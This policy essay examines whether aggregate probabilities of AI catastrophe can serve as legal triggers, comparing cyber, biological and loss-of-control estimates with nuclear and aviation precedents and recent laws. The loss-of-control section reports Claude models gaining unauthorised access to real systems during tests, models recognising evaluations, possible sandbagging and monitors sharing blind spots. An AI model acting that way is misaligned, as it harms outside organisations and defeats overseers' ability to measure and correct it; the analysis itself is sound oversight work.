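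Both worms used tools that the US National Security Agency had developed for breaking into computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the tools in April 2017, and both attacks followed within two months. Halstead and Righetti infer that a shortage of such tools, which they call elite exploits, is the main thing keeping ordinary hackers from launching similar worms. AI that could write elite exploits would remove that obstacle.

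Two worms of this kind did at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025, which gives a base rate of about 13% a year. But two events are too few for a precise estimate. If such attacks come at random and at a steady rate, two in 16 years is compatible with anything from one every 45 years to one every two and a half years. The two attacks also followed from the same leak, so they were not independent, and counting them as one event halves the base rate to about 6%. There is plenty of data on everyday cybercrime but little on the disasters that a law on catastrophic risk would cover.

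Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. Only 17 to 21 people answered in each round. Respondents compared a world with no further AI progress to one in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits within three months. In the second world, anyone can download the AI model, and it has no safeguards.

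| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage, without AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, with AI that helps hackers write elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with AI that helps hackers write elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

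Halstead and Righetti also estimated expected damage by combining the respondents' probabilities in the first row with an assumed cost of $10 billion to $100 billion for a major worm. Expected damage from the first such worm was $2.4 billion a year based on the experts' probabilities (90% range $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million a year based on the superforecasters' (90% range $110 million to $7.8 billion).

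The two groups of respondents directly estimated total damage at $15 billion and $10 billion (third row). These figures include smaller worms, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the harm. They find the direct estimates implausible because these are about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year, so they give more weight to the other methods. If a law limited expected damage to $5 billion, both groups' direct estimates would exceed the limit, but the medians Halstead and Righetti calculated from the groups' probabilities would fall below it.

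Tiny probabilities of enormous losses may explain much of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year. That adds between $0.95 billion and $9.5 billion to expected damage, and even the lower figure is close to the historical average. People who find it hard to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01% could change the total by billions of dollars without noticing.

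As in Righetti's biological model, the ratios vary less than the amounts. Whichever question the respondents answered, their estimates implied that AI help with elite exploits multiplies the risk by about three to five. Regulators should still be cautious about this ratio, because all the respondents had read an earlier version of the report and may have borrowed its reasoning.

The respondents roughly agreed with the report on the size of the risk, but not on who would cause it. They disagreed with it about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level criminal groups are. The similar totals hid these differences, which is the reverse of Fabien's warning that agreement on the parts can hide disagreement about the total. Respondents thought that safeguards on AI models would mainly stop less skilled attackers, so a legal duty to add safeguards would achieve much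 less if most of the danger comes from states.

The survey's dates also became outdated quickly. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level of skill in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti did not test it in depth, but they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would meet their condition, and they now consider both dates too late. The survey's estimates of what would follow if AI reached that level are still usable because they do not depend on the dates.

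Adaptation affects these figures too. AI helps attackers exploit software flaws, but it also helps software companies find and repair them. Because users take time to install the repairs, Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to rise for between two weeks and three months after the release of a model with better hacking skills. After that, they are unsure whether attackers or defenders gain. The risk from a model could be above a legal limit in the spring and below it by the autumn, even if the model hasn't changed.

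### Loss of control, where there is little to count

SaferAI's formula starts with the number of attackers and their attempts. In loss of control, the potential attacker is the AI system, and nobody knows how often it would attempt an attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues intended their method to cover this risk too. But in the 2026 exchange, SaferAI said it was taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control. Models of AI takeover such as Carlsmith's list steps but include no record of how often any of them happens.

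A few minor incidents are the closest thing to data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking skills. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the models online.

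Anthropic found three of the cases among about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. It later found the fourth case in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

An analyst could turn these counts into a rate, but the result depends on which transcripts the analyst includes. Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower. Choosing a reference class is therefore as much of a problem here as it was for AI catastrophe as a whole. The count also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of a Claude model. It is also debatable whether the four cases were loss of control at all, since the models' instructions had described the targets as simulated.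 Even with a precise rate of such break-ins, a regulator would not know how often one would grow into something that people could not stop.

Anthropic has no usable frequencies, so it argues in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe harmful tendencies that appear in all kinds of situations and that the company has not discovered. The report gives four reasons: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, its analysis of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

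The combined strength of the four reasons depends on how much they overlap. Suppose you start with even odds that a model has such hidden tendencies, and each reason alone cuts the odds to a third. If the reasons are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81 (a probability of about 1.2%). If all four rest on the same evidence, the odds fall only to 1 to 3 (25%). Some overlap is likely, because the same company trained the models, designed the tests and interpreted the results. Anthropic also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of the reasons at once.

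Describing risk in words also makes changes hard to measure. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low". Readers can tell that Anthropic had become more worried, but not whether it thought the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for the testing group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident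 that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Lohn's three shares help explain how a reviewer can call a risk low and still find the case for safety inadequate. METR saw little evidence that a catastrophe was coming, but much remained unknown. The reassurance is also temporary, because it rests on what the July models could not do, and Anthropic and its competitors keep building more capable ones.

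The review has limits as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

More access did not remove the difficulty. In November, after seeing far more of Anthropic's private data, METR published a study of a related danger, that AI could speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence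 the reviewers had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. An official panel with the same access might not agree on a number either, and a court could not publish the evidence behind it.

### The three domains side by side

The table compares the three domains on the faults that make an aggregate probability unsuitable as a trigger.

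| Possible fault | Cyber attack | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few past events | Many ordinary attacks, but only two worms since 2009 that did $1 billion of damage | A long record of natural epidemics, but few comparable attacks | A handful of minor incidents during tests |
| Informed people disagree | Medians of 15% and 41% for a $10 billion worm, given more capable AI | A factor of 200 across the middle half of answers | From 1% to 77% for versions of Carlsmith's argument |
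| Wording and averaging change the result | Direct estimates of worm damage are several times the calculated ones | The mean is about 2.5 times the median in Righetti's model | Ratings such as "low" have no agreed value |
| The model's structure changes the result | Links between the number of attacks and their cost | Whether easier attacks tempt more people | Which steps to include, and how to combine overlapping evidence |
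| Later events cannot test the estimate | Yearly losses can test it for common attacks | About 200 years to make a 1.5% estimate implausible | Only lesser incidents can, and their link to catastrophe is unknown |
| The estimate hardly responds to one developer | Tests can measure a model's hacking skill | Laboratory trials can measure how much a model helps | Tests can measure behaviour, but the model may recognise them |
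| A developer or critic cannot examine the basis | Mostly public figures | Some reasoning is secret for safety | Much of the evidence is private to the company |

Cyber estimates come out best in most rows because common attacks happen often enough for a modeller to make a prediction, check it against losses and correct the formula. That advantage shrinks as the harm gets larger. A cyber forecaster estimating the risk of a worm that does $100 billion of damage is in much the same position as a biological forecaster, extrapolating from smaller events without being certain that the largest would follow the same pattern.

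The row on individual developers is more encouraging for all three risks. A regulator can test whether a company's model is skilled at hacking, how much it helps novices in a laboratory, and whether it misbehaves when given the chance. These tests don't produce a probability of catastrophe, but their results are specific to the model tested. The tests for loss of control are the least trustworthy, because a model may behave differently when it notices it is being tested. Hacking tests have less of this problem, although a model could deliberately underperform on them too.

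### Adding the domains together

Careful work on each domain may not produce a reliable aggregate probability. An analyst could estimate cyber, biological and loss-of-control risk separately and add the results. The sum will be nearly right if the probabilities are small and the estimates are accurate.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over some period is between 0.3% and 1.5% for biological misuse and between 0.01% and 10% for loss of control. The ranges are only illustrative. The total then runs from

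0.3% + 0.01% = 0.31%

to

1.5% + 10% = 11.5%

The total is uncertain by a factor of 37, compared with a factor of five for the biological estimate. Loss of control accounts for almost nine tenths of the width of the total's range.

Suppose research establishes that the biological risk is exactly 1%. The total still ranges from 1.01% to 11%, so if the legal limit is 5%, the regulator still cannot tell whether the duty applies. If researchers had instead established that the risk from loss of control was 1%, and learned nothing new about biological risk, the total would be between 1.3% and 2.5%, which is below the limit.

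The least-known part of the total makes it unreliable only if that part might be large. If everyone could be confident that the risk from loss of control was at most 0.1%, the total would stay below 1.6% even if nobody knew the exact figure. But nobody has strong enough evidence for that confidence. METR could not find such evidence in a detailed report on one company's models, and an aggregate probability would have to cover every company's models, including those not yet built.

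## The case for a numerical limit and the nuclear precedent

People who want a numerical limit on AI risk often point to how nuclear regulation developed. Nuclear regulators also started with poor estimates of the risk of reactor accidents.

### Why set a number at all

A company that releases a powerful AI model accepts some risk on everyone's behalf, even if nobody states how much. Supporters of risk thresholds want a legislature, rather than the company, to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit in advance stops a company from seeing its risk estimate first and then declaring it acceptable.

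A common unit also makes it easier to treat different dangers, and different companies, consistently. If regulators set separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology, they might unknowingly tolerate a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that hackers with AI kill 10,000 people, but only one in 100,000 for the same number of deaths from a virus. Limits on the probability of a given number of deaths would expose the difference. They would also let companies choose their own safeguards, so one could screen its users while another filtered its model's answers. The legislature would not have to amend the law whenever someone invented a better method.

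A limit also forces developers to show their reasoning. To demonstrate that a risk is below one in a million, a developer must list the ways harm could happen, give each a probability and say what evidence supports it. A regulator can then look for a missing route or a doubtful figure, which it couldn't do if the developer said only that the model seems safe. Koessler and colleagues admit that this checking would take a lot of effort and expertise, and that regulators might have to make their own estimates.

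### Russell's limit on extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has proposed a numerical limit on the risk of extinction. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe before releasing them, as the law already requires for nuclear power, aviation and medicines, but he gave no figure. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quotes him as saying that if society accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The columnist Tanit Koch also reports his figure for extinction as one in 100 million, but gives the figure for a meltdown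 as one in a million.

Both meltdown figures are much stricter than the American benchmark for severe core damage, which is about one in 10,000 per reactor per year. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors just met that benchmark, the chance of such damage somewhere would be about 4% a year. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because whatever chance of a meltdown people accept, they should accept a far smaller chance of extinction.

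Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That implies a yearly extinction risk of about 0.1%, or roughly 10% over a century. The heads of AI companies, whose estimates he cites, rarely give a yearly rate. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* describes a 2026 podcast in which Russell says that their estimates range from 10% to 50%. If 10% is the chance over ten years, the yearly risk is about 1%, and AI is one million to ten million times too dangerous by his standard.

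Russell's limit is so strict that the disagreement among forecasters hardly matters. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. That is about 0.005% a year, nearly 5,000 times the looser end of Russell's range, which is one in 100 million a year. Even an estimate of one in a million by 2100, close to the lowest in the tournament, would slightly exceed that limit.

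Russell also puts the burden of proof on developers. According to Koch, he wants them to show, before they deploy a product, that the risk of losing control of it is below a strict limit. This avoids one fault of an aggregate probability, because the estimate concerns one company's product, which the company can change.

A risk this small is hard to prove. Suppose the yearly extinction risk would be 0.1% if the developer's safety argument were flawed. By the formula of Ord and colleagues, to show a total risk below one in 100 million, the developer would have to convince the regulator that the chance of a flaw was below one in 100,000. Published science contains errors far more often than that.

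In practice, Russell's limit would ban the most advanced systems until somebody found a way to prove one safe. He might well accept that. He told Whitworth that safe superintelligence is possible, but by a difficult technical path that the industry is not following. A legislature could reasonably agree with him, but the exact number would make little difference to such a law, because a developer who cannot show that the risk is below one in a million also cannot meet a stricter limit of one in a billion.

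In February 2026 Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". This less sweeping approach is closer to a set of domain-level limits than to one limit on catastrophe from every cause.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wants companies to calculate the chance of losing control of AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, names this chance the Compton constant. The name comes from a story, which the paper calls apocryphal, about the physicist Arthur Compton. He supposedly supported the first nuclear test, in July 1945, because he and his colleagues had estimated a chance of less than three in 100,000 that it would ignite the atmosphere.

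PC Gamer reports that Tegmark calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose a threat to humanity. He told companies building superintelligence that it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, the figures would create political pressure for safety rules, which is a much less demanding use than as a legal trigger.

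Engels and colleagues also point out that even a small chance of losing control adds up if people face it repeatedly, for example each time a company builds a more powerful system. If each new system carries a 1% chance of losing control, the chance of keeping control falls to half after about 69 years with one new system a year, or in less than six years with one a month. A law that limited the risk from each system to 1% would therefore allow very different total risks depending on how often companies built new ones.

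They suggest estimating the Compton constant from experiments in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, but their own experiments use simplified games. They also note that experts disagree about its value. Yann LeCun thinks it is negligible, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it at 10% to 20%. Compton's colleagues had an easier problem, because they could calculate from known physics how fast a fireball would lose heat.

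Tegmark's other proposals depend less on a single probability. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which he leads, proposes legally binding safety standards like those in other high-impact industries. In December 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that he would like something like the US Food and Drug Administration for AI. The FDA approves a drug based on trials of that drug, and does not need to estimate the chance that medicine as a whole will cause a disaster.

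### From physical barriers to probabilities

Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports a similar appeal from OpenAI's former safety lead, who wanted "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before companies release models. Nuclear engineers once relied on layers alone, arguing that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident and practically no radiation would escape. In 1966 experts recognised that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through those barriers. Regulators then needed probabilities to argue that such accidents were possible but very unlikely.

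The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the first systematic attempt to estimate the probabilities of serious reactor accidents. A team under the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely an accident is by combining the probabilities of component failures in each chain of events that could cause one.

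Suppose, for example, that a plant loses its outside electricity once every 20 years. Two diesel generators should then start, and each fails to start once in 50 attempts. If both fail, the operators have one last way to cool the core, which fails one time in 20. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of a damaged core from this sequence is:

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in a million

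Engineers add up the results for many such sequences. The calculated risk is too low if something such as a flood or contaminated fuel can disable both generators together. If that happens in one out of 1,000 power cuts, the risk is about three and a half times as high as calculated.

Rasmussen's team estimated the total chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from other hazards, including meteorites, and made nuclear power look extremely safe.

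### How the regulator rejected the total and kept the method

Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The report by Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) assessed the study's achievements and limits and recommended better ways to use risk assessment. According to a summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study had greatly understated the error in them. They also complained that Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms, and that unclear writing made the study's reasoning hard to check.

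In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the American television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said that the team had looked for more precision than its data and statistical tools allowed. He also praised the team's method.

The electricity industry's reviewers were more confident about the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on work by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, concludes that the study's error range was 13 times too narrow and that its average was most likely 12 times too high and at worst nearly four times too low. Correcting the average of one in 20,000 gives a most likely chance of one in 240,000 and a worst case of nearly one in 5,000. If the law had set a limit of one in 10,000 at the time, even the industry's reviewers could not have ruled out that a typical reactor exceeded it.

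On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate, and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told the staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the study, and to attach both the review and the commission's statement to any copies distributed in future.

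Ten weeks later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on spectacular failures such as the sudden break of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that smaller failures and human mistakes, like those in this accident, contributed more to the danger.

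WASH-1400 is the best historical evidence for making estimates early, because it drew attention to a real danger even though nobody could trust its estimate of total risk. It did this by comparing one kind of failure with another. But a legal limit on total risk would have relied on the estimate that the commission had just declared unreliable.

### A number beside other rules

In 1983 the commission adopted safety goals for a trial period. Under the first, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living within a mile already faced. About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the goal allowed an added yearly risk of about five in ten million. A second goal covered cancer deaths among people within 50 miles. The commission also wanted the chance of a large core melt to stay below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and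 a similar figure for core damage became the usual benchmark.

Engels and colleagues say the United States requires reactors to meet this benchmark, but they cite a staff paper about a policy that sets goals. Koessler and colleagues quote the commission's explanation that the goals help it judge whether plants in general need new requirements. A plant does not automatically have to shut down when its estimate exceeds one in 10,000.

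Nuclear regulators call this approach risk-informed because they consider the estimate together with engineering rules. Suppose an operator wants permission to take a backup pump out of service for 14 days at a time instead of seven. Its engineers calculate that this would raise the yearly chance of core damage by one in two million. American guidance treats an increase below one in a million as very small, which counts in the operator's favour. The operator must still keep several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and must monitor the effect of the change. If the plant would depend on a single barrier while the pump was out, the regulator could refuse permission no matter how small the calculated risk was.

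Britain also softens the effect of a numerical limit by using two thresholds. Its nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. A small error in the estimate then usually changes how much the operator spends rather than whether the plant may run. This would help less with AI, because the upper British threshold is only 100 times the lower one, while forecasts of AI extinction in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of nearly 400,000.

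Operating experience also lets engineers correct their figures. A plant can start its diesel generators every month and count the failures. If each generator in the example fails four times in 100 tests, instead of the two the engineers assumed, the calculated risk is four times as high, and the operator knows what to repair.

The corrections have not satisfied the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group. It criticised plant risk studies for assuming that plants always meet safety requirements, although plants reported more than a thousand violations a year. It also said the studies assumed flawless designs and workers who made fewer mistakes than real ones. Its critics could use inspection records to dispute each of these points, but neither side can do the same with an estimate of AI extinction.

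The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five of them have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the American benchmark. The comparison is rough, since the designs differed and a single tsunami led to three of the five, but a regulator can use it to show that an estimate is too optimistic.

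Even a well-tested standard needs an independent regulator. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes how AI companies' urgent demand for electricity has pressured nuclear regulators to reconsider established safety standards. At the same time, governments have reduced the regulators' independence.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation has an even stricter limit. Under American guidance from 1988, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. No manufacturer could test this directly before selling an aircraft, because 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300 years to reach a billion hours.

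Aircraft manufacturers calculate the risk of catastrophic failure from the failure rates of parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft can fly safely with any one of them, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. This method lets regulators enforce a limit on an event too rare to observe. It works because engineers can test the parts and have good reasons to treat their failures as independent.

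Regulators derived the limit from past accidents. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Officials assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the risk equally:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion

So the limit applies to one type of failure on one aircraft. Engels and colleagues give a different limit for aircraft, one in 100,000 per hour, which concerns the rate of deaths.

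Regulators sometimes set one numerical limit for several dangers combined. Koessler and colleagues report that American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Officials replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the old ones. But each launch has one operator, who can change the rocket's path or postpone the launch if the total is too high.

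Limits also vary widely between countries and industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly chance that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A legislature that wanted to copy an existing limit for AI would have to choose which one.

### How far the comparison holds

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) discussed such limits with AI companies and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's summary, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that advanced AI systems are new, constantly changing and useful for almost any purpose, and that little data exists on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it.

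That reply is fair, but a new reactor contained many familiar parts, and Rasmussen's team could use records of how often pumps, valves and generators failed in other industries. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Russell told the Senate forum that AI developers used to design systems component by component, much as nuclear engineers do, but now train huge networks whose internal workings they do not understand. Developers can add separate safeguards to a model and test each one, but they would still have to show that the safeguards do not all fail for the same reason. For example, a monitoring model might have the same blind spots as the model it monitors.

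A reactor is also a defined system. Engineers have its drawings, know where its fuel is and can estimate who lives downwind. People can use a general-purpose AI model to write hospital software or to help commit a crime, and they can build it into products that its developer has never seen.

The probability of a deliberate attack is hard to estimate even for a reactor. Unlike a random pump failure, an attack can be aimed at the weakest safeguard and timed for when a backup is under repair. WASH-1400 left out sabotage, and American regulators require plants to defend themselves against an attacking force of a specified strength without estimating how likely an attack is. Attackers are also central to biological and cyber risk from AI, and in a loss of control the AI system itself may work around the safeguards.

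Reactors also change slowly. Many run for 40 years or more, so an operator can apply lessons from early failures to the same plant. The commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, 11 years after WASH-1400. AI companies release new models every few months, and data about one model may be a poor guide to the next.

These differences are smaller for common cyber attacks, and a developer can repeatedly test whether a safeguard stops a specific kind of request. The nuclear and aviation precedents support starting such estimates now, while they are still poor, and eventually setting limits for one model or one type of failure. For this reason, SaferAI used WASH-1400 as a partial model for its work on cyber attacks.

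Nuclear regulators have never made a plant's licence depend on the chance of a meltdown anywhere in the world. If they had, an American operator in 1986 could have made every repair at its own plant and still faced a shutdown because of the reactors at Chernobyl. Under a limit on the aggregate probability of AI catastrophe, each developer could likewise be shut down because of other developers' systems, however safe it made its own.

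## Triggers that do not state a probability

Lawmakers have so far regulated advanced AI without setting a limit on the probability of harm. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains no such limit, and neither does the voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote in 2026 (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*), do not contain one either. The table shows what triggers the main duties and powers.

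| Law or code | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | Training took "greater than" 10²⁵ computing operations | The law presumes that the model is among the most capable, and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| AI Act, Article 93 | "Serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" | The Commission may request safeguards |
| Code of Practice | The model reaches a risk tier "defined in terms of model capabilities" | The company may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
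| SB 53 | Training took "greater than 10^26" operations | The developer must publish a report on each new model, and a developer with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| RAISE Act | The same | Similar duties, with faster reporting of incidents |

Some of the definitions do include probability. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Code calls for companies to estimate both for four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. But a company may express the estimate in words such as "unlikely", so the Commission could receive percentages from some developers and verbal descriptions from others.

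In defining catastrophic risk, California and New York set numerical thresholds for the severity of the harm but not for its likelihood. Both define it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

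The lack of a stated probability matters little, because the duty to publish depends on computing and revenue, and most incident reports are triggered by harm that has already happened. Developers must report such incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours.

These duties are light, so a rough trigger may be good enough. But Article 93 also lets the Commission restrict or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. An order that takes a model away from its users needs a better justification than a request for a report, and two American cases from 2026 show how hard it is to write a condition for such an order.

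### Two ways to stop a model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

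Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the order. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an "unacceptable risk" that someone will divert a product to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for that concern in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using it to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

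Lutnick did not explain how large a risk was unacceptable. His letter also did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. The method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models over such narrow weaknesses would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

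Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress then asked for the missing explanation. The letter to the Commerce Department on frontier model export controls (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office requests the technical evaluations behind the finding, the criteria for lifting the order, and any results from testing rival models against the same standard. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

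The order avoided one fault of an aggregate probability, because it concerned two models that Anthropic could change. But it gave Anthropic almost nothing to challenge. If Lutnick had put the chance of diversion at 8%, Anthropic could at least have asked how he got that figure. Some of the evidence may have been secret for good reason, and the members of Congress offered to hear it in a classified meeting. Even so, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the department could have published guidance on what the threat was and what a company must do to remove it.

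Anthropic's proposal would make the government prove much more. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed the same limits as in California and come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

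The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals will deal with some of the other criticisms.

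A hearing under this bill would force the government to give the reasons that were missing in June, but the word "imminent" could exclude serious dangers. In Righetti's model, the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths was about 1% if AI greatly helped science graduates. If a single AI model were responsible for all of that risk, the chance in any one month would be about 0.08%, and a judge could reasonably find that the danger was not imminent. Yet the expected toll would be at least 100 deaths a year, twice the number in the bill's definition.

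Imminence is easier to show when a danger has a visible beginning, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, but by then a court order might no longer help.

### What a court asks of an agency

American judges have long dealt with regulators who cannot measure a risk exactly. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the evidence came mostly from much higher exposures, and OSHA assumed that no level was safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in what is usually called the Benzene decision. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that OSHA first had to find that existing conditions posed a significant risk and that a change in practices could reduce it.

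Stevens added that this requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". An agency need not calculate the exact probability of harm, and it may use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists support them. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour to be significant. He left agencies to judge the risks within that millionfold range.

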